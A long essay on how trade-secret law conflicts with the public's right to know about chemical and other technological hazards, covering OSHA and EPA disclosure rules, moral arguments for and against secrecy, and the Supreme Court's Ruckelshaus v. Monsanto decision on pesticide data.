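# Trade Secrecy and the Public's Right to Know About Technological Hazards

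## What trade secrets are and what a right to know claims

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because competitors lack it and that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. A right to know is a moral or legal claim that people exposed to a hazard are entitled to information about it. The two conflict when the same information, such as the name of an ingredient, is worth money to a rival and useful to someone the product might injure. Governments have faced this conflict over pesticides, industrial chemicals, drug trials and the fluids that drillers pump underground to release gas, and more recently over artificial intelligence (AI).

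Suppose a factory worker comes to a clinic with numb hands after weeks of cleaning metal parts with a solvent. The solvent's drum carries only a trade name. The safety data sheet, which the supplier must send to workplaces that buy the chemical, describes the hazards but leaves out the chemical's name because the manufacturer claims it as a trade secret. The doctor wants the name to look up what the substance does to nerves. The manufacturer fears that a competitor could learn the name and copy the product.

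In the United States the doctor can get the chemical's name, but the procedure depends on the urgency of the case. In an emergency the employer or manufacturer must supply the name, and can ask for a confidentiality agreement only once circumstances permit, according to *Trade Secrets*, a legal guide from Louisiana State University. The treating doctor or nurse decides whether there is an emergency, according to NOAA's *Trade Secrets*, a federal training page. Weeks of numbness will often not qualify. When there is no emergency, the workplace rule of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA 1985) requires the doctor to show a need for the name and a means of keeping it confidential. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a parallel rule for chemicals that facilities report to their communities. It requires the doctor to write down the grounds for suspecting exposure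 and for thinking that the name will help, certify that they are true, and promise to use the name only for the stated health needs, according to EPA's *Trade Secrecy Claims for Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Information* (1988).

It is hard to say how often secrecy harms patients. The director of a Michigan poison control centre told Weinhold (2010), in *Mystery in a Bottle*, that missing information on pesticide ingredients had delayed treatment in some of the centre's cases, but this is one centre's testimony, not a measurement. Secret ingredients are fairly common, though. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Hazardous Chemical Exposure Control System* found that about 40% of the chemical products in use at two semiconductor plants in South Korea contained at least one secret ingredient (186 of 428 at one plant, 168 of 432 at the other).

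### What the law counts as a trade secret

For most of the twentieth century, US courts relied on the definition of a trade secret in the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of judge-made law published in 1939 by the American Law Institute, an association of lawyers and judges. The definition covers "any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information" that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. The business has to use the information continuously, as it would a recipe or a machine, so a one-off fact such as the amount of a secret bid does not qualify. Information can still be a trade secret if employees and others pledged to secrecy know it. The Institute said that an exact definition was not possible and listed six factors for courts to weigh, including how many outsiders know the information, how carefully the owner guards it, what it cost to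 develop and how easily a rival could get it by proper means.

Later legislation turned some of those factors into requirements. Nearly every US state has enacted the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law from 1979, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners sue in federal court. The European Union also adopted its Trade Secrets Directive in 2016, with wording close to that of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property.

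| Text | What can qualify | Source of its value | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of Torts (1939) | A formula, pattern, device or compilation in continuous business use | Advantage over competitors who do not know or use it | Substantial secrecy; the owner's precautions are one factor of six |
| Uniform Trade Secrets Act (1979) | Information, including methods, techniques and programs | Actual or potential value from others not knowing it | Rivals cannot readily find it by proper means; the owner must make reasonable efforts |
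| Defend Trade Secrets Act (2016) | All forms of business, financial, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information | As in the Uniform Act | As in the Uniform Act |
| EU Trade Secrets Directive (2016) | Information of any kind | Commercial value because it is secret | People who normally handle such information do not generally know it or have ready access; the holder must take reasonable steps |

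The newer texts are stricter about the effort a holder must make to keep information secret, but they cover more kinds of information. They no longer require continuous use, and the two American acts expressly count potential value. The Uniform Act was meant to cover, among other things, costly research which proves that a process will not work. The wider coverage matters for safety because a company's record of what went wrong with a product looks more like that kind of knowledge than like a recipe.

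Under all four texts, a rival may discover the secret by honest means, including reverse engineering, which means working backwards from a finished product to find out what is in it. When OSHA wrote its chemical rule in 1983, it added the words "including chemical name or other unique chemical identifier" to the Restatement's definition. In 1985 a federal appeals court held that this addition went further than state law because it protected names a competitor could readily discover in a laboratory, and OSHA deleted it. If a rival's chemist can buy a drum of the solvent and readily identify it, the name was never a trade secret, and the clinic should have been able to find it on the data sheet from the start.

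Lawyers also disagree about what kind of right a trade secret is. *Into Uncharted Waters* (Kilic, 2024) traces how US trade secret law moved from a rule about fair dealing between competitors towards a form of intellectual property, whereas European law does not recognise an exclusive property right in trade secrets. American negotiators wanted TRIPS to call trade secrets property, but the treaty instead refers to "undisclosed information" and to practices contrary to honest commerce. If a trade secret is property, a government that publishes it may owe the owner compensation, a question that US courts have addressed in disputes over pesticide data. If the law only forbids dishonest dealing, a regulator who publishes a name to protect workers has not obviously broken it. The EU directive also has exceptions for whistle-blowing and for protecting a legitimate interest that EU or national law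 recognises.

### Patents and confidential business information

A patent, by contrast, requires the inventor to publish how the invention works, and in return nobody else may use it without permission for a fixed term, normally twenty years from the application. The patent holds even against someone who arrives at the same invention independently, which is why the law requires the invention to be new. The owner of a trade secret publishes nothing and keeps the protection for as long as the secret lasts, but has a remedy only against people who obtained it improperly, for instance by theft, bribery or breach of confidence. A trade secret need not be new, and the Restatement extended protection even to an improvement that any good mechanic could have made.

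A company that patents a solvent formula has to describe it publicly, but one that keeps the formula secret doesn't have to tell anyone unless another law, such as a right-to-know law, requires it to.

They also involve a wider category, confidential business information (CBI), which is commercial information that a government receives and agrees, or has a duty, not to publish. EPA includes both trade secrets and other business information that a federal agency may withhold under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The secret bid that fails the Restatement's test could still be CBI. Under EPA's community rule, a company may claim only the specific identity of a chemical as a trade secret in its reports. It must also file an explanation of why the identity deserves secrecy, and it may mark any CBI in that explanation as confidential. A neighbour who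 doubts the claim may therefore find that parts of the explanation have also been redacted, or removed before publication.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of right

A hazard is a capacity to cause harm, and a risk is the likelihood and severity of that harm in the conditions people actually face. The solvent is as toxic in a sealed tank as in an open bath, but the worker leaning over the bath runs the greater risk. To judge that risk, the doctor needs to know the solvent's toxic effects, its concentration, the hours of contact, and whether the ventilation works. Risk-relevant information here means anything that would change a reasonable outsider's estimate of how likely or severe a harm is, or of how well someone is controlling it.

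US workplace rules are mostly about hazards. Even when an ingredient's name is secret, the data sheet must give its exposure limits, properties and effects, according to an OSHA letter in ILPI's *Criteria for trade secret status* (2001). The supplier may withhold the name, and according to OSHAcademy's *Trade Secrets*, the current rule also lets it withhold the exact percentage in the mixture.

During the original rulemaking, nearly everyone accepted that workers should have the warnings and precautions, but they disagreed over whether manufacturers should have to disclose the chemicals' names. Chemical manufacturers told OSHA that secrecy about some names was essential to keeping a business viable. Unions answered that they needed the names to evaluate the hazards themselves, and companies that bought chemicals wanted the names too. Warnings alone do not meet the unions' need, because a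 worker without the name must trust the manufacturer's reading of the evidence, and nobody outside the company can look for studies that the manufacturer missed or played down.

A right to know can be a right to be told or a right to ask. OSHA's *Hazard Communication* (1983) contains both. Workers receive labels and training without requesting them, but someone has to seek access to written records. The right to ask is much weaker because it helps only people who already suspect something. *The worker's right-to-know*, a journal article on gaps in the principle, counts the employee's need to start the process as one of them. In the 1970s most American workers could hardly have started it. Federal officials had identified 19,000 commercial substances with known toxic effects, and most entered workplaces under one of almost 100,000 trade names. As Derickson (2025) recounts in *Fighting Toxic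 Ignorance*, the officials concluded that about 90% of the workers exposed to toxic chemicals had no meaningful information about their risks.

### Why companies withhold

Companies have several reasons for keeping such information back, including competitive advantage, as with the solvent, and security. They often give these reasons together. A map of where a plant stores its most toxic gases could help a saboteur without revealing any recipe to a rival. Such a map is an information hazard, meaning information whose publication could itself help someone cause harm. EPA's community rule excludes claims about the location of chemicals from its trade-secret procedure.

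The remaining reason for secrecy is to avoid blame. *Secrecy and Access in an Innovation Intensive Economy* (Lyndon, 2007) treats assessing risk and protecting commercial value as legitimate interests, and distinguishes both from the wish to escape scrutiny, which it calls "camouflage". Its evidence includes an EPA amnesty from 1991 to 1996, in which manufacturers handed in eleven thousand old, unpublished studies and reports of adverse reactions. Competition explains little of why they had withheld this material, since a company can claim confidentiality for a study it files with a regulator. Nor does competition explain why an employer would withhold the results of workers' periodic medical examinations. Derickson writes that Eugene Pughsley, a steelworker at a coking plant in Indiana, told OSHA in 1975 that his employer did this.

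It is often hard to tell whether a company wants to keep information from competitors or from people it may have harmed. Hwang Yu-mi went to work at a Samsung chip factory as a high school senior, bathing silicon wafers in chemicals, and died of leukaemia at 22. *2 words keep sick Samsung workers from data*, a 2016 Associated Press investigation by Lee, found that South Korean authorities had repeatedly let Samsung use trade-secret concerns to block the release of information about chip workers' exposure to chemicals. A competitor might learn something about the process from such records, but a sick worker might also use them to show that the job caused the illness. In a statement that R&D World published with the story, Samsung denied ever "intentionally" keeping information from workers. The story also noted that South Korean law forbids public agencies to keep corporate secrets when disclosure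 is necessary to protect life and health, but sets no penalty for breaking the rule.

If every competitor already had the information, a firm would have no competitive reason to keep it secret, but it might still fear sabotage or lawsuits. Trade-secret law rests on the competitive reason, and the conflict between trade secrecy and the right to know is about that reason alone. The legal definitions do not determine whether the competitive reason has moral weight against the safety of outsiders.

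### Four choices in every disclosure law

Anyone who drafts a disclosure law has to decide what companies must disclose, to whom, when, and who checks a claim of secrecy. EPA's community rule is a convenient example because it specifies all four.

A company that withholds a chemical's name must instead give a generic class that describes the chemical's structure. State officials must identify and publish the health effects of each secret chemical. Residents can therefore learn what family the chemical belongs to and how it affects people, but not which chemical it is.

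The rule uses tiered disclosure, which gives different audiences different amounts of detail. EPA receives the full filing. A state governor can get it by written request but may share it only with state employees. The public and the local fire department get a version with the chemical's name removed. Doctors and nurses can get the name under the same conditions the clinic faced.

How soon the name is disclosed also depends on who asks. A doctor in an emergency must be given it immediately, while a member of the public who petitions for it may wait nine months for EPA's decision. The secrecy has no end date, because EPA treats a claim as valid until it decides otherwise. The alternative is time-limited confidentiality, which lapses on a set date or event unless the company justifies it again. Lyndon favours a fixed limit even for the few secrets she would allow.

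The company must file substantiation, the evidence that what it withholds is a genuine trade secret. It must state how it guards the chemical's name, who else knows it, how disclosure would harm its competitive position and what affects the cost of identifying the chemical by analysis. When EPA reviews a claim, it first decides whether the company's answers would justify secrecy if they were true, and only then checks whether they are true. But EPA reviews a claim only when it chooses to or when someone petitions. A petitioner must name the company and enclose a copy of the filing that contains the claim, so an outsider has to find that filing before objecting to it. OSHA likewise examines the evidence when a company has refused a request and someone has complained.

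## The moral case for trade secrets and its limits when outsiders bear the risk

EPA's community rule largely leaves it to outsiders to challenge a company's claim of secrecy. Whether outsiders or the company should bear that burden depends on how strong the company's moral claim to its secret is and whether it holds against people the secret might harm. Defenders of trade secrets give four main justifications: that they reward labour, encourage innovation, keep commerce honest and respect the freedom not to disclose one's ideas.

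Suppose a family draws its water from a well downhill from the plant that makes the solvent. Nobody in the family buys the solvent or works at the plant, and nobody asked whether they minded living below it. They bear some of the risk and gain nothing from the secret. The reasons that justify keeping it from a rival manufacturer may not justify keeping it from them.

Much of the philosophical argument goes back to an exchange between Edwin Hettinger and Lynn Sharp Paine. In 1989 Hettinger argued that intellectual property needs a strong justification, because many people can use the same idea at once, unlike a field or a car. He accepted only one justification, that it encourages innovation, and suggested abolishing most kinds of trade secret and relying more on patents. Paine replied in 1991 that trade secret law rests instead on individual liberty, confidential relationships, common morality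 and fair competition.

### Reward for labour and the incentive to innovate

The argument from labour holds that people deserve the fruits of useful work. On this view, exclusive use of a good solvent formula is a fitting reward for the chemists who spent years finding it, and a rival who takes the formula takes what they have earned. Early American courts and commentators often reasoned this way, according to *The Public History of Trade Secrets* (Kapczynski, 2022). Hettinger objected that every invention draws on other people's earlier ideas, so the inventor's labour accounts for only part of its market value, and that society can reward labour in other ways, such as fees or prizes.

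Even if the argument succeeds, it justifies withholding the formula only from people who want to profit from it without having done the work, and the family doesn't want to make solvent. It is hard to see how years in a laboratory could earn anyone the right to keep the neighbours from knowing what is in their water.

The argument from incentives is that companies would do less research on new products if rivals could copy a formula at once, because research is expensive and copying is cheap. Trade secret law delays the copying, and on this view society gains more from the extra research than it loses while others can't use the formula. Kapczynski describes a more recent version based on efficiency, that legal protection lets firms spend less on guarding their secrets and share them more easily.

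Hettinger saw a paradox in restricting the use of ideas now to increase the supply later. He thought trade secrets were worse than patents in this respect because their owners never have to publish them. Paine doubted that incentives were the main point of trade secret law, since it protects customer lists, which firms would keep anyway, and allows rivals to reverse-engineer a product.

The argument from incentives depends on adding up gains and losses, and the family's illness is one of the losses. Hiding a hazard also weakens the incentive to innovate, since a company that can sell a dangerous solvent as though it were safe has less reason to look for a safer one. But if enough customers gain from a cheap solvent, their gains may outweigh these losses, and the argument would then favour secrecy. Anyone who thinks the family has a claim regardless of the total needs another argument.

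### Honest dealing and the freedom to stay silent

Trade secret law developed largely around breaches of trust. In *Peabody v. Norfolk* (1868), which Kapczynski recounts, a textile manufacturer showed a secret process to an employee who had promised by contract not to reveal it. The employee took the process to a competitor, and the court sided with the manufacturer. This reasoning doesn't depend on treating the secret as property. Breaking a promise is wrong, as is lying or paying a bribe to get information, and people who profit from such a wrong should have to stop. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in a 1917 Supreme Court case, "The property may be denied, but the confidence cannot be." Paine gives the example of three entrepreneurs who show an investor their cookie recipe and lose their business because the investor sells the recipe to a multinational.

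The family has broken no promise and bribed no one, so the company has no complaint of this kind against them. It might have one against an official who promised secrecy and then published. Kapczynski argues that an agency should not be able to limit the public's right to know simply by making such a promise. That seems right where health is at stake, because two parties can't agree to cancel what one of them owes to a third. A company that relied on the promise might still fairly ask for compensation.

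Paine starts from people's right to decide whether to disclose their ideas, and to whom. People's thoughts are part of who they are, and forcing them to reveal those thoughts would invade their privacy and probably change how they think. They keep this right when they tell a colleague in confidence, because otherwise people could hardly work together on an unfinished idea.

Sissela Bok's *Secrets*, a book from the early 1980s on the ethics of concealment, supports part of this view. In passages that Richard Lee quotes in *Bok* (2011), she holds that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does, and that some control over secrecy protects identity, plans, action and property.

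If this argument works, it justifies keeping the secret from everyone, including the family. But it is weaker for a company than for a person, because a chemical manufacturer has plans and property but no inner life to invade. For corporations, Paine relies mostly on an argument about trust: without legal protection, employers would hire relatives and friends, which would shut out people with fewer connections. Her argument is also about ideas, and once the solvent reaches the well, the company is contaminating its neighbours' water as well as keeping an idea from them.

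Paine accepts that some relationships, and even some kinds of knowledge, create duties to disclose. One of her examples is a seller, who must tell buyers about hidden defects and health risks. The family has bought nothing, but they have had less chance than a buyer to refuse the risk, so it would be odd if the company owed them less.

Caulfield (2021) takes a more permissive view in *None of Your Business Ethics*. He argues that companies have a wide moral privilege to keep secrets if we consider what individuals may claim from one another rather than the purposes of the market as a whole. When managers can achieve a required end with or without disclosure, he thinks they may choose not to disclose. On this view, the solvent company could say nothing and clean up its waste water instead. But the family would not know whether it had, and evidence of how well a company controls a hazard is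 itself information about the risk. Caulfield also thinks that transparency is more useful for regulating others than for regulating oneself, so a legislature might have good reason to require disclosures that managers need not volunteer.

Hettinger puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts the flow of ideas, while Paine puts it on whoever demands disclosure. But Paine expected these positions to lead to different answers mainly where neither secrecy nor openness is critical to immediate human needs. Safe drinking water is an immediate need, so the disagreement should matter less when drinking water is at risk than when the secret is a marketing plan.

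### Harm, consent and democratic control

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), holds that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others. When a company releases a chemical that gets into a family's well, its silence contributes to the harm by keeping the family from testing the water or drinking something else. The company might object that the chemical does the damage, not the silence, but the company also released the chemical.

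The case would be different if the company secretly knew a cure for a disease it had done nothing to cause. It might have a duty to help, but that duty could not be based on the harm principle. The principle also justifies only disclosures that could help prevent harm, which would usually exclude the exact temperature at which the plant mixes the solvent.

A large benefit to customers is not enough to justify secrecy, because the neighbours who bear the risk have not consented to it. A patient who agrees to an operation has no complaint about a risk she knew of, understood and was free to refuse, but the neighbours don't even know about theirs. By keeping the risk secret, the company therefore loses a defence it might otherwise have had, that the neighbours knew of the risk and chose to stay.

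However, knowing about a risk doesn't by itself give the family a choice. They may not be able to afford to move, and if every neighbour had a veto, nobody could run a factory or drive a car. When people cannot individually refuse a risk, the principle of consent supports a more modest demand that they have the information they need to take precautions, bargain or sue, and take part in whatever decision their community makes about the plant.

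Kapczynski bases her case on that collective decision. Citizens can't govern markets, or hold companies to account for the risks of their products, without the information to assess those risks. She concedes that disclosure may sometimes undermine investment, but argues that in a democracy the public should decide whether to accept that loss. This is a good argument for letting the public decide, but it doesn't settle what the public should choose. A legislature can vote for secrecy, and a majority that wants cheap solvent can outvote one village, which would then have to rely on the arguments from harm and consent.

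### Would disclosure stop companies from testing?

So far the company has known something that the family does not, but often nobody knows. Wagner (2009), in *Using Competition-Based Regulation to Bridge the Toxics Data Gap*, writes that US regulators have little information to evaluate the possible hazards of chemicals. Lyndon (1989), in *Information Economics and Chemical Toxicity*, argues on economic grounds that markets undersupply information about toxicity and that better-designed laws could produce more of it.

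A toxicity study is expensive to produce but cheap to copy, so the company that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. Much of the rest goes to people like the family, who pay the company nothing. Buyers also won't pay extra for a safer solvent if they can't tell it from a more dangerous one, so a manufacturer gains little from finding out which kind it sells.

Opponents of disclosure reasonably reply that a company that must publish whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Suppose a voluntary test costs $1 million and the result is worth $2 million to the company, because it can redesign the product or avoid later claims. If the company can keep the result secret, it runs the test and makes a net gain of $1 million.

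Now suppose the company must publish the result. It sees a 30% chance of a bad result, which would cost it $10 million in lost sales and lawsuits, and a 70% chance of a clean one, which would bring in $1 million of extra sales. On average, publication costs it $2.3 million, so it does not run the test. If the chance of a bad result were only 10%, publication would cost $100,000 on average, and the company would run the test. The figures are invented, but they show why the objection matters. Disclosure discourages testing most when the company suspects that its product is dangerous, which is when outsiders most need the tests.

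Secrecy is a poor remedy, though. It protects the family only if the company voluntarily acts on a bad result, and EPA's amnesty in the 1990s showed how much companies can keep in their files. Even when companies need not publish, they have a reason to avoid studying hazards, since a court may later order them to hand over a damaging study. Wagner (2004), in *Commons Ignorance*, argues that existing laws worsen the shortage of health and environmental information.

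A more direct remedy is to require testing. A manufacturer that can't sell a product until it has filed certain studies gains nothing by staying ignorant. US law requires such studies for drugs and pesticides but not for many other chemicals. If companies had to publish the tests they now run voluntarily on those chemicals, they could well run fewer. That risk is a good reason to combine disclosure with a duty to test, but a much weaker reason to keep existing results secret.

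Companies also worry that rivals will free-ride on their data. A manufacturer may pay for animal studies, only to see a competitor file the published results with a regulator and win approval for a similar product without paying for its own. The arguments from labour and incentives are strong here, because the competitor profits from work it didn't do, and companies that expect this will spend less on studies.

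But the law can make a study's data public and still require competitors to pay a share of the study's cost if they rely on the data to sell a product. *Compensating Manufacturers Submitting Health and Safety Data to Support Product Registrations*, a law journal note, discusses such payments. They don't solve the whole problem, since a competitor might file the study with a foreign regulator that requires no payment. That risk could justify withholding some of the raw data a foreign regulator would want to see, but not hiding from the family that the solvent damages nerves.

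### Is it enough to tell the regulator?

Companies can also argue that the public has a claim only to protection. A regulator with its own toxicologists can protect the family better than they can protect themselves, so the company needs to tell only the regulator. New York once had a similar rule for patent medicines, which had secret formulas despite the name. Their makers had to disclose the ingredients to the health department, which could not publish them. The state's highest court upheld the rule in 1918. As Kapczynski points out, Judge Benjamin Cardozo did not think the rule needed this confidentiality to be valid. He treated the lack of wider disclosure as a shortcoming the law could tolerate.

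The case is part of her evidence that a strong right to keep secrets from the public, not just from competitors, is historically new. In 1892 a Minnesota court upheld a law that made sellers of a lard substitute name its ingredients and their approximate proportions. The US Supreme Court rejected a syrup maker's claim to a secret formula in 1919. In 1937 it upheld a South Carolina law that made fertiliser companies print detailed ingredients on the label, even though the companies said they had spent millions of dollars on their formulas and nobody argued that fertiliser was dangerous.

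Kapczynski contrasts these decisions with a 2002 decision in which a federal appeals court ruled against a Massachusetts law requiring tobacco companies to disclose cigarette ingredients. The court treated the disclosure as a taking, the legal term for a government's seizure or destruction of private property, which requires compensation.

The older cases support her claim, with qualifications. In 1912 the Supreme Court expressly left open whether a state could force a company to reveal a secret formula, so the rule became firm only later. The cases are also mostly about labels for buyers, and the family isn't buying anything. And they establish what a legislature may require, not what companies told the public before a legislature acted. In practice companies kept plenty secret, as the patent medicines show.

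Morten (2023) argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* that most major federal regulators may lawfully publish at least some trade secrets, although many officials and scholars believe the law generally forbids it. He adds that the government may have to pay when it publishes them, and that Congress has forbidden a few agencies, notably the Federal Trade Commission, to do so.

His historical example is from 1941, when Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found deadly contamination in an antibiotic made by Winthrop Chemical. The company falsely told the agency that the problem affected only one batch. The FDA then told the press about the problem and gave details of a manufacturing process that Winthrop had kept from its competitors, including that machines for two different drugs stood next to each other. Much of what competitors learned was which factory layouts to avoid. Winthrop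 reformed its process, and the agency introduced manufacturing controls for the whole industry.

Disclosing information only to the regulator is not enough when the regulator may be wrong. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed hundreds of people in 2018 and 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft and later let it fly again. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, asked for Boeing's technical submissions so that independent experts could evaluate that decision. The FAA refused and the group lost in the district court, so passengers had to rely on the FAA's own judgement.

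By contrast, the federal agency that inspects medical laboratories published its report on Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, even though the company had invoked trade secrecy. Outside experts concluded from the report that the company's secret testing device was unreliable, and Theranos soon voided or revised tens of thousands of test results.

If regulators publish more, companies may share less with them. An FDA spokesperson said in 2020 that drug companies would volunteer less information if they could not trust the agency to keep it confidential. Morten answers that agencies rarely have to rely on goodwill, because they can demand documents, send inspectors and sometimes refuse to approve a product. But he also describes agencies losing money and staff, and such agencies may depend on goodwill more than their legal powers suggest.

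Morten's more persuasive answer is to control who sees the information. He proposes "gardens" of secret information, to which an agency admits researchers and other noncommercial users on terms that keep competitors out. Independent engineers could then check the FAA's work without revealing Boeing's designs to its rivals. This would help the family only if the people admitted are free to say publicly whether the water is safe.

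### A four-part test

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when a company withholds information for competitive reasons.

1. Is the information relevant to risk? If it is not, the company may keep it secret.
2. Is publication necessary? Outsiders may need the information to protect themselves or to check the regulator. If a doctor or an inspector can do everything that is needed, the company need tell only them.
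3. Would the company suffer a real competitive loss? It would if a rival could learn something useful that it could not readily find out by honest means. Embarrassment, lawsuits and the loss of customers who want a safer product do not count.
4. Is there a less costly alternative? The company may be able to publish a result without the recipe, for instance, or charge rivals who use its data.

Anyone demanding publication should show that the information is relevant and that outsiders need it. The company should have to prove the loss it would suffer from publication, because it holds most of the evidence. Outside researchers have also tried to measure such losses, for instance with fracking fluids.

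Sometimes disclosure would cause a real loss and no alternative would harm the company less, so either the company must bear the loss or outsiders must bear the risk. When the risk is serious, the company should bear the loss, because none of the four justifications entitles it to keep people unaware of a danger it has created. The state can compensate the company if the loss is severe. A large loss can reasonably outweigh a slight risk. Kapczynski would give legislatures the power to require disclosure of any fact about the nature of a product, even without evidence of danger. The four questions address when a legislature has good reason to use that power.

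A soft drink with a secret recipe is an easy case. The company may keep the recipe secret because the exact blend of flavourings doesn't usually change anyone's estimate of harm. If the drink contains milk, the company should say so on the label, because milk is dangerous to some people with allergies and they need to know before they drink it. A rival gains almost nothing from learning this.

The solvent's toxic ingredient is a harder case. A doctor can use its name to look up symptoms, and a laboratory can use it to decide what to test the well water for. Telling doctors in confidence helps only people who are already ill and suspect the cause. The company also can't know in advance everyone the solvent will reach, so it has to publish the name.

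An ingredient's name is not a trade secret if rivals can readily identify the ingredient. If they can't, the company may lose its lead by publishing the name, but it can limit the loss by giving only a rough concentration and keeping the exact proportions and the manufacturing process secret. Publishing only the chemical's general class would reduce the loss further, but it would often not tell the laboratory enough, so the name should be public.

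Now suppose that the company's own animal study finds nerve damage at doses close to those in the well. The result is relevant to the family, who drink the water every day, and the regulator might act on it, but perhaps slowly. Other scientists also need the study to check the company's interpretation. Publishing it would cause some real competitive loss, because a rival could avoid the same compound without paying for its own study. The company can recover part of that loss by charging competitors who rely on the data, and it can withhold details of the formula that have no bearing on the result. Delaying publication would also save the company money, but the family would keep drinking the water in the meantime.

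The answer changes if the company had tested a prototype, found it toxic and abandoned it before exposing anyone to the compound. The failed test is then the kind of costly negative result that the Uniform Trade Secrets Act was meant to protect. But a competitor might be selling the same compound, and the people living near the competitor's plant would need the result. The company that ran the test isn't the one harming them, but it has the study and the competitor doesn't. In that case the law could reasonably require the first company to give the study to the regulator, and make the competitor pay for it.

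## 1972 to 1984: pesticide data and the constitutional protection of trade secrets

Under US pesticide law, a manufacturer that wants to sell a pesticide must give its safety studies to the government, and a competitor that relies on those studies may have to pay for them. Since 1978 the law has also allowed the public to see most of the studies. Monsanto, which invented and sold pesticides, argued that the law took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court's 1984 decision in the case is still the leading authority on when a government must pay for publishing a trade secret.

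### What manufacturers had to file and what Congress promised them

Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947, a manufacturer had to register each pesticide with the Department of Agriculture before selling it across state lines. If the department asked, the manufacturer also had to supply the formula and the tests supporting the claims on the label. As Justice Blackmun (1984) recounted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, the Act forbade officials to publish formulas but did not mention health and safety data. In practice, the department kept those data confidential too.

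Public concern about pesticides led Congress to rewrite the law in 1972. EPA, which had taken over registration two years earlier, now had to determine that a pesticide would not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" before registering it. The company that wanted to sell the pesticide had to supply the studies EPA needed to decide this. Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it filed.

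In return, the 1972 law let companies mark parts of a submission as trade secrets or as commercial or financial information. If EPA agreed, it could not publish the marked material, and it needed the owner's consent to use that material to assess a competitor's application. If EPA disagreed, the company could go to court before EPA released the material. EPA could use the remaining data to assess a competitor's product if the competitor offered to pay.

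Congress had not defined a trade secret, however. EPA thought the term covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Manufacturers sued, and several courts applied the broad definition in the *Restatement of Torts*, under which a toxicity study could qualify. EPA then could not publish much of the evidence it had used to approve pesticides.

In 1978 Congress changed the rules again, allowing EPA to release the methods and results of health, safety and environmental tests even if they were trade secrets. EPA still had to withhold manufacturing and quality-control processes and the identity of deliberately added inert ingredients (those that dissolve, dilute or stabilise the active one), unless it found disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. It also could not give the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the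 owner's consent, which made it harder for a rival to use a published American study to win approval abroad.

The 1978 law also set time limits on a company's control over its data. For ten years, no competitor could rely on a company's studies of a new active ingredient without that company's permission. A competitor could rely on most other data if it offered to pay, and an arbitrator would set the price if the two companies could not agree. The duty to pay ended fifteen years after the original filing.

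### Monsanto's claim, period by period

A federal trial court in Missouri sided with Monsanto and barred EPA from applying the 1978 provisions. It held that competitors were getting "a free ride at Monsanto's expense", and that EPA's approval and the product label gave the public all the assurance it needed. The Supreme Court overturned that ruling. Blackmun wrote that publication can act as a check on EPA's decisions and lets people assess risks specific to their own use of a pesticide, and that it was up to Congress to decide how much the public should see.

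The Court did accept that a trade secret can be property. Missouri law treated it as property, and its owner can sell it or put it in a trust. EPA cited Justice Holmes's remark that "the property may be denied", but Blackmun thought Holmes had only found the question irrelevant to the case he was deciding.

A regulation can reduce the value of property without being a taking. To decide whether it is one, courts usually weigh three factors from *Penn Central*, a 1978 case about a plan to build an office tower above New York's Grand Central Terminal: the economic impact on the owner, the character of the government's action (for example, whether it resembles seizing land for a road), and how far the action interferes with the owner's "reasonable investment-backed expectations". Such an expectation is a belief about how the law will treat the property that the owner had good reason to hold and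 relied on when spending money, so merely hoping for secrecy is not enough.

The Court found that Monsanto's expectations were enough to decide the case, and it asked what the company could reasonably have believed when it filed each set of data.

| When Monsanto filed the data | The pesticide law at the time | Would later publication be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No rule on publishing health and safety data | No |
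| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | An explicit promise not to publish trade secrets or use them for competitors | Yes, under certain conditions |
| After 30 September 1978 | EPA may publish most health and safety data | No |

Before 1972, companies' best reason to expect secrecy was the Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law that punishes federal employees who reveal trade secrets without legal authority. The Court held that the Act did not guarantee secrecy, because Congress could authorise disclosure later. Companies in an industry that had long attracted public concern and regulation should have foreseen this possibility.

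Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed with this part of the ruling. The government's policy before 1970 had been to keep the data confidential, and she thought the criminal penalty in the Trade Secrets Act gave companies at least as much reason to expect secrecy as the 1972 law did. Heavy regulation could not explain the difference between the periods either, since Congress regulated pesticides more heavily after 1972. Her objection is strong. The majority's best reply is that the 1972 law made a specific promise to the companies submitting data, whereas the Trade Secrets Act was a general rule for officials.

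That promise protected the data from 1972 to 1978, but only if they were trade secrets under Missouri law and Monsanto had marked them as such. Publication would destroy Monsanto's advantage over competitors, so it did not matter that the company could still use the data afterward, for instance to develop new products.

After September 1978, Monsanto knew before filing that EPA might publish its data. If it filed anyway to obtain a registration, it had little basis to complain when EPA did what the law allowed. Monsanto argued that the government was making it give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to sell. The Court replied that the government may regulate pesticide sales and may require a company to disclose data as a condition of entering the market, as long as the company knows the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate public interest. A company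 that valued its secrets more than American sales could forgo registration and sell the pesticide only abroad. Monsanto kept filing data after 1978.

The Court left the whole pesticide law standing, although Hattingh (2025) says in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* that it struck down part of the law. EPA could publish even the data it had promised to keep secret, and Monsanto's remedy was to sue the government for compensation afterwards.

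### Tobacco ingredients and a split majority

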